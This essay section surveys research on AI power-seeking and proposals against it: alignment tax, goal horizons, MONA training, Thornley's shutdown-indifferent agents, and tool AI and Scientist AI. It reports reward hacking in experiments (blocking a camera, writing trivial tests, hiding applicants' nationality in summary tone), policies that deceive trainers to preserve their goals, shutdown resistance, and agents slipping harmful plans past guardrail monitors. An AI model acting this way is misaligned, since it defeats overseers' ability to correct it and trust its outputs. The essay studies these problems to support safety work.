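Some defenders think the danger comes from difficult tasks themselves, whatever the agent's goals. In 2023 Rob Bensinger asked readers to imagine picking a plan at random from those that would achieve something superhumanly ambitious, such as building a fast computer emulation of a human brain, with shorter plans more likely to be picked. He thought carrying out the plan would almost certainly kill everyone, because most plans that succeed at such tasks are dangerous.

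Turner disputes this in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. He points out that instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals, whereas Bensinger's claim is about most successful plans. He also argues that neither claim predicts what an AI system will do unless we assume something about how it chooses plans. He calls this the system's psychology, meaning anything that affects how it computes its next action.

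Turner separates two questions that Bensinger's argument treats as one: how much success an agent must give up to be safe, and whether it will give that up. The amount, which Turner calls the alignment tax, depends on which plans would work in the world. Whether the agent accepts the loss depends on its decision process. Suppose the best plan overall has a 95 percent chance of success and the best safe plan has an 80 percent chance. The tax is then 15 percentage points. A system that picks the plan most likely to succeed won't accept that loss, but a system that first discards every dangerous plan will. If the tax were zero, only the agent's psychology could make it dangerous, and if no safe plan could succeed, the danger would come from the task itself.

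The tax determines how much an agent gains by choosing the dangerous plan, which is G in the earlier comparison. The agent's values determine how much the plan's harm counts against choosing it. Someone who shows that the tax is high has therefore shown only that G is large.

A commenter accepted that psychology matters in principle but doubted that this answers Bensinger. If you close a door between two containers of gas, you won't trap more than 55 percent of the particles on one side, though in principle you could with a device that tracked them and moved the door extremely fast. The fact that hardly any arrangements of the particles are so uneven is a good explanation of why you fail. In the same way, if most successful plans are deadly, that might be enough to explain why a particular AI system's plan would be deadly. Turner replied that it would still be wrong to blame the plans themselves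 rather than the way we generate them. The commenter claimed only that the arguments so far hadn't ruled out that the AI case is like the gas.

Whether a system chooses a safe plan depends on how strongly its way of planning favours safe plans, compared with how rare those plans are. Suppose that one successful plan in a thousand is safe, and that a system is 100,000 times as likely to think of any given safe plan as of any given dangerous one. About 99 percent of its successful plans will then be safe. If only one successful plan in a billion is safe, the same system will almost always find a dangerous one. A person closing a door can't favour some arrangements of the particles over others in this way, but a model trained on human writing has seen mostly plans by people who didn't want to kill everyone. Training that rewards only success could weaken any bias towards safe plans that the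 model gets from this writing. Turner himself allows for the conjecture that optimising hard for success would by default produce systems that select dangerous plans, partly because such plans are so common.

### Whether a rational agent must keep its goals

A system with bad values would be less dangerous if it let people change them. Bostrom expects most agents to resist such changes, and Gallow's figure of two times out of three gives that view some support. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that rationality doesn't require an agent to resist.

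Southan and colleagues don't dispute that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. But they argue that an agent that gives up its goal is never irrational in the sense of failing to take the means to a goal it has at the time. Suppose a robot wants to plant 1,000 trees tomorrow, and tonight it lets someone erase that goal. Tonight it still has the goal, but the time for planting hasn't come. Tomorrow it plants nothing, but by then it no longer has the goal, so it isn't failing to do what its goal requires.

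In a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one critic thought the dispute was only about words. The critic wrote that the agents to fear are those that care about something incompatible with human values the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. Even if nobody could accuse Gandhi of inconsistency afterwards, it is hard to imagine him taking a pill that would make him want to kill people, because people would die as a result.

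The critic is right about planning agents. A robot that compares its options tonight by how many trees it expects to exist will predict 1,000 if it keeps its goal and none if it doesn't, so it will refuse the change even without a rule against changing goals. But Southan and colleagues may be right that rationality doesn't require such a rule. If so, an agent that lets people change its goals isn't making a mistake in reasoning, and greater intelligence alone wouldn't lead it to start resisting. Engineers would still have to work out how to build such an agent.

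### Whether a few agents would be enough

Thorstad's argument gives stronger support to the claim that a typical AI system wouldn't seize power than to the claim that no system would. Carlsmith's power-seeking premise requires only that some systems seek power.

In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein (who also defended language agents) and Hawthorne make a similarly modest case. They concede, citing Gallow and Tarsney, that the exact force of instrumental convergence is still under investigation. But they treat it as one of several reasons to expect alignment to fail, so it only has to lower the chance that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points. They guess a 50 percent chance that an AI system seeks power and self-preservation, a 40 percent chance that people treat it very badly, and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if both happen. Multiplied together, these give a 4 percent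 chance of catastrophe.

Bad treatment could strengthen an agent's reasons to seek power. If developers kept destroying AI systems and replacing them with better ones, and frustrated most of the systems' goals, such a system would resemble the agent whose prospects are worth only 0.05, which tries to take power even when the odds are poor. By treating AI systems well enough that they have something to lose, people could reduce this part of the risk without solving alignment.

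Even if a few agents were willing to go to extremes for power, they would still have to succeed. Rory Svarc, one of the critics, notes that states often have conflicting goals without destroying each other. Cappelen and colleagues reply that states deter one another because their powers are roughly comparable, and that humanity might be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI system. But if many systems had similar abilities, well-behaved ones might be able to stop the others, unless they all shared the same flaw. If a single system were far ahead of the rest, its values would matter much more than those of the average system. Tarsney says that a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent will tend to seek power would be more than enough to worry about, and many people would say the same of 5 percent.

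## Why goals with short horizons give less reason to seek power

Even an agent without scruples may not seek power if the benefits would come too late for it to care about them. Gaining power usually means giving something up now, such as time on the task, for benefits that come later. So G, the expected gain from taking power, depends on the agent's goal horizon. For example, an agent that cares only about the next minute gains nothing from a fortune that takes a year to build.

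### When an investment in power pays off

Suppose an agent can earn a reward of 1 at every step for ever. It can also give up its reward for k steps while it gathers money, computing power or influence, and then earn 1 + b at every later step. With a discount factor of γ, the steady reward is worth 1/(1 − γ) in total, and investing is worth γᵏ(1 + b)/(1 − γ). The agent therefore invests when

γᵏ(1 + b) > 1

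Suppose gathering power takes 100 steps and doubles the reward afterwards, so k is 100 and b is 1. The agent then gathers power only if its discount factor is above about 0.993. With a discount factor of 0.99, it keeps its steady reward instead.

A fixed end also limits the horizon. Suppose the agent values every reward fully up to step T and none after that. It earns T if it doesn't invest and (T − k)(1 + b) if it does, so it invests when T is greater than k(1 + b)/b. In the same example the threshold is 200 steps, because the agent needs 100 steps to gather the power and another 100 to make up for the reward it missed.

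| Steps given up (k) | Reward afterwards (1 + b) | Invests if γ is above | Invests if T is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.999 | 1,100 steps |
| 100 | 2 | 0.993 | 200 steps |
| 100 | 100 | 0.955 | 101 steps |
| 5 | 2 | 0.871 | 10 steps |

A short horizon is much less reassuring when power is very useful. An agent with a discount factor of 0.955 halves the value of a reward for every 15 steps of delay. Yet if power would multiply its reward by 100, it is almost indifferent between taking its steady reward and going without reward for 100 steps to gain power. A discounting agent will accept such a delay if the multiplier is large enough. A fixed end to the horizon protects better here, because an agent that cares about nothing after step 100 will never spend 100 steps gathering power, however useful power is.

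Neither kind of limit helps if the agent can gain power before its horizon runs out. A more capable agent would presumably need fewer steps, so a horizon short enough for one system may be too long for its successor. On the other hand, the model assumes that the investment can't fail. If failure were as likely as success and left the agent with nothing, even a very patient agent wouldn't invest to double its reward.

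The theorems about power-seeking also depend on how patient the agent is. The household robot at its dock stays on under 18 of the 24 reward functions if it cares about its long-run average reward. If it cares only about the next step, it compares only being off with being in the kitchen, and it stays on under 12. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adds that impatient agents might still tend to accumulate short-term power. Under certain conditions, the most powerful position for an agent that looks one step ahead is the one with the most options at the next step, even if all of them are dead ends.

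A short horizon can also weaken an agent's restraint. H, the expected loss from the harm the agent does, shrinks if the harm comes late. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, an injury a year from now counts for less than 3 percent of its full weight. An impatient agent with decent values may therefore do things for a quick gain that a patient agent with the same values would refuse.

### A month's work and a month's horizon

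A system can complete a month-long task without having goals that extend beyond that month. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts a robot fetching coffee, which needs to survive only until it delivers the coffee, with agents whose broader goals give them reasons to pursue subgoals over much longer periods. So the measured growth in the length of tasks AI systems complete is not, by itself, evidence that they care about the distant future.

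But a month leaves plenty of time to seek power. If each step is an hour, a 30-day project has 720 steps, well above the threshold of 200 for an investment that takes 100 steps and doubles the reward. A system that cares only about the project could therefore gain by spending its first four days acquiring more computing power, legitimately or not. Carlsmith thinks that myopic agents are more likely than others to give up power once they are done with it. That would make a permanent takeover less likely, but a system that doesn't care what happens after the project also has no reason to repair any damage it caused.

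The end of the project must also be hard to move. If the system earns a reward for every hour until the project ends, it has a reason to keep the project going. Carlsmith mentions the stranger possibility that an AI system could manipulate the measurement of time, for example by stopping and restarting its internal clock.

Companies may not want AI with short horizons. Carlsmith observes that people and institutions have long-term objectives and will probably want AI to pursue some of them, such as running a factory. Systems with short horizons could do parts of this work, but someone else would have to divide it up and judge whether each part served the long-term objective.

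### Whether training on long tasks lengthens the horizon

Reinforcement learning usually takes place in episodes, which are stretches of activity over which the training algorithm adds up rewards. Nothing that happens after an episode affects its total. In a later analysis of how AI systems might come to scheme against their developers, Carlsmith says he thinks longer episodes, or training designed to teach long tasks, make a system more likely to care about what happens after the episode.

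When training rewards only what happens within an episode, a shorter episode leaves an agent less time to benefit from an investment. Imagine a sales agent that normally sells one unit a day but can give up 20 days of sales to double its daily sales afterwards. In a 30-day episode, it sells 20 units if it invests and 30 if it doesn't, so training discourages the investment. In a 60-day episode, it sells 80 units if it invests and 60 if it doesn't, so training encourages it.

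The dispute is over the time after the episode. Training never directly rewards an agent for caring about that time, and an agent that gives up reward during the episode for a benefit after it ends scores worse. This holds whether the episode lasts five minutes or a month. A participant in *Non-myopia stories*, an online discussion of how models might come to care about what happens after the episode, says many people would expect myopia by default, since a model has no apparent reason to care about a period for which it gets no reward.

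One counterargument is that a goal without an end date may be simpler to learn than one with an end date. For example, "sell as much as possible" is simpler than "sell as much as possible until midnight on the 30th". The two goals usually lead to the same behaviour, and differ in training only when the agent has a chance to sacrifice this month's sales for next month's. If such chances are rare, the simpler goal may survive training, as an unintended goal did in CoinRun.

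An agent with a long-term goal might also deliberately keep training from changing that goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes a policy that behaves as its trainers want throughout training, so that they don't modify it, and then pursues its own goal. Having a distant goal wouldn't reduce such an agent's reward. But the agent would only behave this way if it already had the goal, so this explains how a long horizon could persist but doesn't explain how it would arise.

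Finally, developers may want AI with a longer horizon. A company that cares about next year's profit can't wait a year to reward each action, so it might reward actions that look likely to increase that profit. If it judges them well enough, the agent that earns the most reward may be one that cares about next year. Another participant in *Non-myopia stories* thinks this sort of cause is the most likely, and guesses that AI will end up with long horizons mostly because nobody tries very hard to prevent it.

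Training on longer episodes encourages a system to plan over the whole episode, which may be long enough to gain power. Whether the system also cares about what happens after the episode depends on which goals networks learn easily, and the lack of reward after the episode doesn't determine that. Short training steps don't guarantee a short horizon either. A language model is trained to predict one word at a time, yet it writes coherent paragraphs and has learned a good deal about how careers and wars unfold over decades.

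### Training one step at a time

One way to keep horizons short is to change what training rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward and the rewards that follow. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, proposes crediting it with only its immediate reward and an approval score, so that training optimizes only one step ahead. The score comes from an overseer, either a person or another AI system, who judges how useful the action looks for the rest of the task.

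| Training method | What each action earns |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … |
| MONA | r₀ + approval |

Under MONA, an agent that gives up immediate reward to gather power gets no credit for the larger rewards that come later. Training will teach it to gather power only if the overseer approves of that step. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps make sense to the overseer.

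Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers didn't want. Their example with the longest sequence of actions, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. The game ends when a camera sees a box go in, but if the agent blocks the camera first, it can push in a second box for more reward. Blocking the camera is an investment like the ones above, since it takes extra steps now and brings more reward later. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera, but an agent that optimised one step at a time didn't.

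*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from data that DeepMind released for a neural-network version of this experiment. Ordinary training produced reward hacking 91.5 percent of the time, while MONA never did and its agent did what the designers intended 99.9 percent of the time.

The other two experiments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning a reward if the program passed its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that almost any program would pass. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs, as measured by tests it hadn't seen. In the second, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only its summaries. The researchers had built the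 data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. After ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model did about as well as it could without using nationality.

In each experiment, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in how far back training passed them. This is good evidence that a short training horizon removes an incentive for harmful multi-step plans. None of the experiments gave a model a chance to take power over people, so the evidence about power-seeking is indirect.

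The method also has limits that matter more for power-seeking than for loan applications:

- It doesn't prevent harm that takes a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write a program that simply memorised the expected answers. Developers have to choose steps too small for the agent to do anything disastrous in one of them, which becomes harder as agents become more capable.
- The agent still has an incentive to influence its approval score, for example by making an action look better to a human rater than it is.
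- Overseers may approve of gathering power. If a manager thinks that more computing power or wider access will help with a project, MONA will teach the agent to seek it.
- Approval must not depend on what actually happens. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the decisions of a second, unchanging copy of the loan model, the agent learned to pass nationality to that copy through the tone of its summaries.
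- A model may bring goals from elsewhere, such as a character it learned in earlier training. MONA removes a reason to acquire harmful plans, but it doesn't remove goals that the model already has.

The same feature of MONA that makes a system safer also makes it less capable. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which baffled the best human players and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who couldn't see the point of the move wouldn't have approved of it, so a system trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. Developers can train a system to optimize over several steps instead of one, which tends to improve performance but also makes reward hacking more likely. In early 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they thought better monitoring would be enough, but they suggested that much more capable systems might need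 it.

Approval also takes a lot of human effort if people have to give it at every step. Heath tried to replace the perfect approval scores in Camera Dropbox with a learned model of them. His best agent never hacked its reward, but it did the intended task, pushing a box into a hole, only 11.9 percent of the time. He trained it for about 1,500 steps, compared with around a million in the original experiment, and thinks it hadn't learned enough. An agent that rarely completes the intended task has had little opportunity to learn how to cheat, so we can conclude little from this pilot about whether learned approval is safe.

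### Agents that don't mind how long they run

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025) instead proposes letting agents care about outcomes far in the future but training them not to care how long they keep running. He calls an agent's whole sequence of states and actions, up to its shutdown, a trajectory. His condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), requires an agent to have preferences between many trajectories of the same length and none between trajectories of different lengths. By "prefers" he means only that the agent reliably chooses one option over another. An agent with no preference chooses at random.

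Lacking a preference between two options differs from valuing them equally. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. This pattern would be impossible if the three flavours had numerical values. An agent that valued a short life and a long one equally would start to resist shutdown as soon as the long one became slightly better, but an agent with the lack of preference that Thornley wants would still have no preference after any improvement.

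In practice, an agent can rarely choose its lifespan and can only change the odds. Thornley proves that an agent that satisfies POST and some other conditions will ignore the probabilities of different lifespans. Such an agent compares options by adding up how well each would go for every possible lifespan. Suppose an agent wants paperclips, and people may shut it down early or late. It can leave the odds alone, or spend one paperclip's worth of wire to make an early shutdown less likely.

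| Option | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Chance of early shutdown | Expected paperclips | Sum that Thornley's agent uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 10 | 100 | 50% | 55 | 110 |
| Pay to delay shutdown | 9 | 99 | 10% | 90 | 108 |

Unlike an ordinary maximiser, Thornley's agent won't sacrifice anything to avoid shutdown. He compares it to a person who is certain that they can't affect their chance of dying at any given moment. The proposal's main attraction is that the agent won't resist shutdown even if its goal is badly misaligned. Thornley doubts that developers can reliably train agents to share our values, or even to dislike resisting shutdown, because what counts as resistance depends on complicated human preferences. For example, avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resistance, but avoiding it by pleasing the user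 doesn't. A simple condition such as POST (preferences only between same-length trajectories) may be easier to teach.

Money pumps might undermine the proposal. A money pump is a series of trades in which an agent with gaps in its preferences may pay for something it could have had for free. The agent might fill those gaps to protect itself. Thornley answers that it can instead make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but engineers only need it to be possible.

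To train such agents, researchers let them play the same game many times and reduce the reward for repeatedly choosing the same game length. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate, and its best policy is to choose at random. With two lengths and the reward setting used in later experiments, an agent that has chosen the long game ten times in a row gets 59 percent of the usual reward for choosing it again and 169 percent for switching to the short one. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tried this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, with simple agents that collected coins on a grid.

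In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks. On grids the agents had not seen in training, they chose fairly randomly between lengths of time. In the time they chose, they collected an 11 or 18 percent larger share of the available coins than ordinarily trained agents did, depending on the algorithm. Cullen and colleagues suspect that the randomness kept the agents from memorising the training grids.

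Newer results in *Towards shutdownable agents*, a post about the same project, come closer to testing shutdown resistance. The researchers trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to choose at random between the best short option and the best long one. They then asked whether the models would accept a lower score for every possible lifespan in exchange for a better chance of running longer. The average probability of accepting fell from 62 to 30 percent for Qwen and from 42 to 23 percent for Llama. The share of questions on which accepting was the most likely answer fell from more than half to 1 percent or less for both models.

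This result is encouraging because the training had never included such trade-offs. But Thornley's condition requires an agent never to give anything up for a longer life. If Qwen faced ten such choices and drew each answer independently with these average probabilities, it would give something up at least once about 97 percent of the time, though it would almost never do so if it always gave its most likely answer. Llama also overgeneralized, becoming reluctant to extend its life even when doing so improved its score for every lifespan. Both models were answering multiple-choice questions, which is very different from having the means to copy themselves to another server.

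Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the proposal sacrifices too much performance. He imagines a game that lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button, which extends it to five. A perfect agent of Thornley's kind presses the button half the time, however many coins it could collect in the extra steps. If the short game offers 1 coin and the long one 100, it collects 50.5 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 100. Yet both count as perfectly useful by Cullen and colleagues' measure, which compares the coins each agent collects only with the most it could have collected in a game of the length it chose.

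Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the gap and accept it because an agent that reliably chose the longer game would, by their definition, prefer to keep running, and such an agent might resist shutdown. The loss may be smaller outside such games, where agents can seldom choose their lifespan with certainty and Thornley's agent would not have to choose at random whether to switch itself off. But some loss remains. In the paperclip example, the agent's expected output is 55 paperclips when it could have been 90.

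Whether this drawback is worth accepting depends on how likely other agents are to resist shutdown when it matters. Thorstad compares them to his dog, who would rather eat whatever he finds on a walk but drops it when asked. An agent that cares about what people want could prefer to keep running and still stop on request, especially if the request suggested that carrying on would be dangerous. Thornley agrees that developers should try to build such agents. He offers his proposal as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to give agents the right values or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown. He and Thorstad therefore disagree mainly about how likely developers are to fail at both.

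The proposal also leaves the agent with much of its reason to seek power. In the earlier example, an investment takes 100 steps and then doubles the reward. If people will shut the agent down after either 50 or 1,000 steps, not investing earns it 50 in the short life and 1,000 in the long one, for a sum of 1,050. Investing earns it nothing in the short life and 1,800 in the long one. The sum is higher if it invests, so by Thornley's rule it should. The agent would let people switch it off at any time, but it could go on gathering resources until they did, so the proposal depends on people noticing in time.

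They might also have to notice other agents that it had created. *Towards shutdownable agents* concedes that POST doesn't rule out creating other agents if doing so helps for every lifespan. Exact copies would be just as easy to switch off as the original, and the original wouldn't give up anything to hide them in order to postpone its own shutdown. It might still hide them for another reason, such as if they would make more paperclips when nobody was watching.

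## Whether advanced AI needs planning agents

MONA and Thornley's proposal both aim to make agents safer, on the assumption that someone will build them. Other researchers doubt that anyone needs to. A system that only answers questions might be able to do the same work, and it would have no goal of its own, short-term or long-term, that power could help it achieve.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" in 2012. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) described a large collection of specialised AI services. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true.

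| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Where people decide | What should keep goals out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | A question and some data | A recommended action, its likely effects and some alternatives | Before anyone carries out the action | The software stops once it has made its recommendation |
| AI services | A task with clear limits | A finished piece of work, such as a translation or a design | When they choose tasks and review results | Each service has only its own limited task |
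| Scientist AI | A question, its context and a possible answer | The probability that the answer is correct | When they choose what to do about the probability | Training never rewards the effects of an answer |

### Tools that stop before acting

Karnofsky's proposal was part of a critique of the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage in which he objected that the institute seemed to neglect the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can, though he still does the driving. He thought most software worked this way. IBM's Watson answered questions by itself on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well display its best guesses with a score for each.

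*Tools versus agents* sets out his two definitions. Tools and agents both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool explains it to the user, along with its likely effects and other actions that would score well. Suppose people ask for a way to prevent human suffering and the system finds two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. A tool would list both and people would presumably choose the second, but an agent might already be carrying out the first.

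This protects people from obviously terrible plans. It helps less when a plan looks good but has a harmful effect that the explanation leaves out, and a short explanation of a complicated plan has to leave out most of it. A driver will notice if a route leads into a lake, but a health minister can't check a 3,000-step plan for reorganising hospitals so easily. Carlsmith remarks that if a person's part in a system doesn't meaningfully constrain what the system does, it may make no difference whether a person or a machine performs it.

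*Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, redescribed Karnofsky's proposal as a planning oracle that doesn't modify itself. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. The name fits because such a tool does all the work of planning except the last step. By Carlsmith's definition, even a system that can only answer questions may be a planning agent, if it chooses its answers to promote an objective. Google Maps doesn't choose routes to get drivers to some other destination, but taking away a much more capable adviser's ability to act doesn't guarantee that its advice would be equally free of other aims.

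### An economy of services

Drexler's answer to the problem of the scheming adviser is to choose carefully what its training rewards. He distinguishes between optimising advice for the results of giving it and optimising it for the results of following it. Suppose a treatment cures 70 percent of the patients who take it. If an honest description persuades half of all patients to take it, 35 percent of all patients recover, but if an exaggerated description persuades 95 percent, about 67 percent recover. A system trained to maximise recoveries will therefore learn to exaggerate. If developers instead score each recommendation by how well patients do when they follow it, the score is 70 percent either way, and the system gains nothing by exaggerating. Drexler warns that competition may still favour systems that produce appealing messages, since people choose which advisers to use.

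The distinction is part of a larger picture that Drexler calls comprehensive AI services. He thinks people want services from advanced AI, and that researchers have imagined it too much like a mind. A translation system, for example, could become superhuman at translating and still do nothing else. It could learn a great deal about the world, since this helps with ambiguous sentences. Other services would develop new services, so AI could speed up AI research without a single system that rewrites itself. Agents would be one kind of product among many, and he argues that very general ones "offer no compelling value".

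Drexler accepts that a wide range of goals would give an agent reasons to seek power, but he uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue that not all intelligent systems would have such reasons. If any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, it can go with a limited goal that gives no reason to seek power, and some intelligent systems don't pursue goals in the relevant sense at all. This is a good argument that superhuman ability doesn't require power-seeking. But it leaves open which systems people will build, and Drexler concedes that an economy of services could make dangerous agents easier to build.

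A collection of services might also amount to an agent. Carlsmith imagines a company that wants to automate its chief executive's long-term planning. One system predicts how a plan would affect earnings, another generates plans that the first would rate highly, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into tasks for further systems. Together they form a planning agent with the goal of raising the company's earnings, even though none of the individual systems needs to be trying to do that.

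Drexler's modular approach may not remove planning, but it makes planning easier to supervise. The company can read the plans that pass between the systems, and it can replace the ethics predictor with people. In a single large network, the same steps might be hidden.

### A predictor without a stake in the outcome

Scientist AI is a more ambitious attempt to keep goals out, because it tries to keep them out of the calculation itself and not only out of what happens afterwards. Its world model generates theories that could explain the observations and weights them by how simple they are and how well they fit. Its inference machine then averages over these theories to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. If two theories have equal weight and only one implies that a new drug damages the liver, the machine should report a probability of about 50 percent. An ordinary neural network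 might settle on one theory and give a wrong answer with high confidence.

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system threatens human control only if it combines intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goal-directedness. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A program trained only to estimate accurately whether a picture shows a cat has no such preference, though it would acquire one if its training counted pictures of cats double. Their proposed Scientist AI is intelligent but can only report probabilities, and it should have no goals. It also keeps no memory between questions, which would make it harder to pursue a goal over time.

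The Scientist AI design also addresses the worry that AI might pick up motives, such as a wish to survive, from human writing. Scientist AI should treat "somebody wrote that X is true" as an observation, and whether X is true as a separate question. It can then explain a plea for survival without sharing the wish, as a historian can explain a general's ambitions.

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop the idea. It started in June 2025 with $30 million, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, or $40 million, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In 2026 it published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a mathematical safety argument by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues. Its central requirement is consequence-invariance, which means training must never select a predictor because of what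 happens when people use its predictions. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that this avoids the feedback that would otherwise teach the system to manipulate people.

Consequence-invariance doesn't prevent predictions from having consequences. If a trusted system announces that a bank has a 90 percent chance of failing, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. If it announces 2 percent, they may leave their money in the bank, and that forecast comes true too. When several forecasts would each fulfil themselves, accuracy gives no basis for choosing between them. Bengio and colleagues therefore leave the choice to separate code with written criteria, which people can inspect. This seems sensible, but it shows that even with a pure forecaster, someone sometimes has to decide which future is better.

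Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would make serious harm too likely even with a safety filter that withholds risky answers:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R

Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues don't calculate R or C for a real system, but they argue that both should be small. Serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger on many different questions in a coordinated way, which is very unlikely by accident, and training contains no signal that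 would favour it.

The argument for a small R is the part most open to doubt. Suppose a catastrophe requires the predictor to miss 20 separate warning signs. If it has an independent 1 percent chance of missing each, the chance of missing all 20 is 1 in 10⁴⁰. But neural networks often make related mistakes for a single reason. If one predictor in a thousand had a blind spot that covered all 20 signs, the chance of missing all 20 would be at least one in a thousand. Such a predictor would fail in the same way as one that aimed to cause a catastrophe, even without having that aim. Experiments are needed to find out how often training produces such blind spots.

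Important parts of the design are also missing. Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but don't have a complete algorithm for it. They admit that the predictor could have beliefs it can't express in language. Their guarantee doesn't cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents people build around the predictor.

### From a predictor to an agent

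Building an agent around a predictor takes little extra work. A short program can query the predictor for which of several actions is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, add the result to the predictor's input, and repeat. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent this way, even by accident. They pointed out that the same is true of a language model that has learned only to continue text. If the text describes someone with a goal, the model continues with what such a person would probably do next.

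Suppose the user wants a company to win a contract, and the program queries the predictor about 500 possible plans. The predictor estimates that the best honest plan has a 60 percent chance of success and that bribing an official has an 80 percent chance. The predictor isn't biased towards bribery, and its estimates may be perfectly accurate, but the program picks the plan with the highest estimate, so it bribes the official. Choosing the honest plan would lower the chance of success by 20 percentage points, a loss Turner calls the alignment tax, and the program's selection rule excludes any plan with such a loss.

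LawZero's remedy is a second copy of the predictor, used as a guardrail. It estimates the probability that an action would cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The guardrail could serve other companies' agents too. But an agent that tries many plans may find one the guardrail misjudges. If the guardrail wrongly approves 1 in 10,000 harmful plans and the agent proposes 50,000, at least one will get through about 99 percent of the time, assuming independent errors. TRT World reports that Bengio told The Guardian the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. LawZero would therefore need resources like those of the leading companies, and Bengio hopes a successful demonstration will persuade donors, governments or the companies themselves to provide them.

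### Why people might want agents anyway

Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect planning agents, and he puts the most weight on their usefulness. Planning is a very general way to accomplish tasks in a complicated, unfamiliar environment, especially one that allows few chances for trial and error. Such tasks include selling a product, running an experiment, and many smaller ones, such as finding out what the people involved want. Even a system that only makes predictions might benefit from planning which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to pursue.

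His second reason is that agents may be the cheapest way to get the abilities people want. In his analogy, companies have an incentive to make flammable tables if flammable wood is the cheapest material, even though customers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. Similarly, companies may not have enough data to automate each task separately, so they may do better to train one general agent and adapt it. A network trained hard enough on something else, such as predicting text, might also develop internal planning because planning helps with that task.

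Carlsmith treats these reasons with caution. He says that people who infer that AI will need some ability because humans use it for the same task have quite a poor record. The self-driving cars of 2021, for example, had little of the broad understanding of what is going on that one might have expected them to need. The first popular chatbots are a later example. In 2022 and 2023 they did a lot of useful work within single conversations, such as translating, drafting letters and correcting code, without pursuing a plan from one day to the next.

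The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such tools would still lose out to agents. One of his reasons is that having a person approve every action is slow and expensive. He also argued that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose what to compute, which data to collect and which experiments to run will learn faster than one that can't. In a later remark that Carlsmith quotes, he used Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps, and wrote that people want to reach their destination "without doing any driving" rather than get good advice.

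The economic argument is strong when a person must approve every step. Suppose a task takes an AI system 200 steps of 10 seconds each, and a person needs two minutes to approve a step. The system alone finishes in 33 minutes, but with approvals the task takes more than seven hours. If only the 10 most important steps need approval, the task takes 53 minutes. This supports Drexler's view that competition gives companies little incentive to hand over strategic decisions, because such decisions are relatively rare. The example doesn't support Karnofsky's tool AI, which leaves every action to a person. Carlsmith thinks the pressure to remove people will grow as AI gets faster. In this example, a system ten times as fast would spend most of its time waiting even for those 10 approvals.

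### Rhymes chosen in advance

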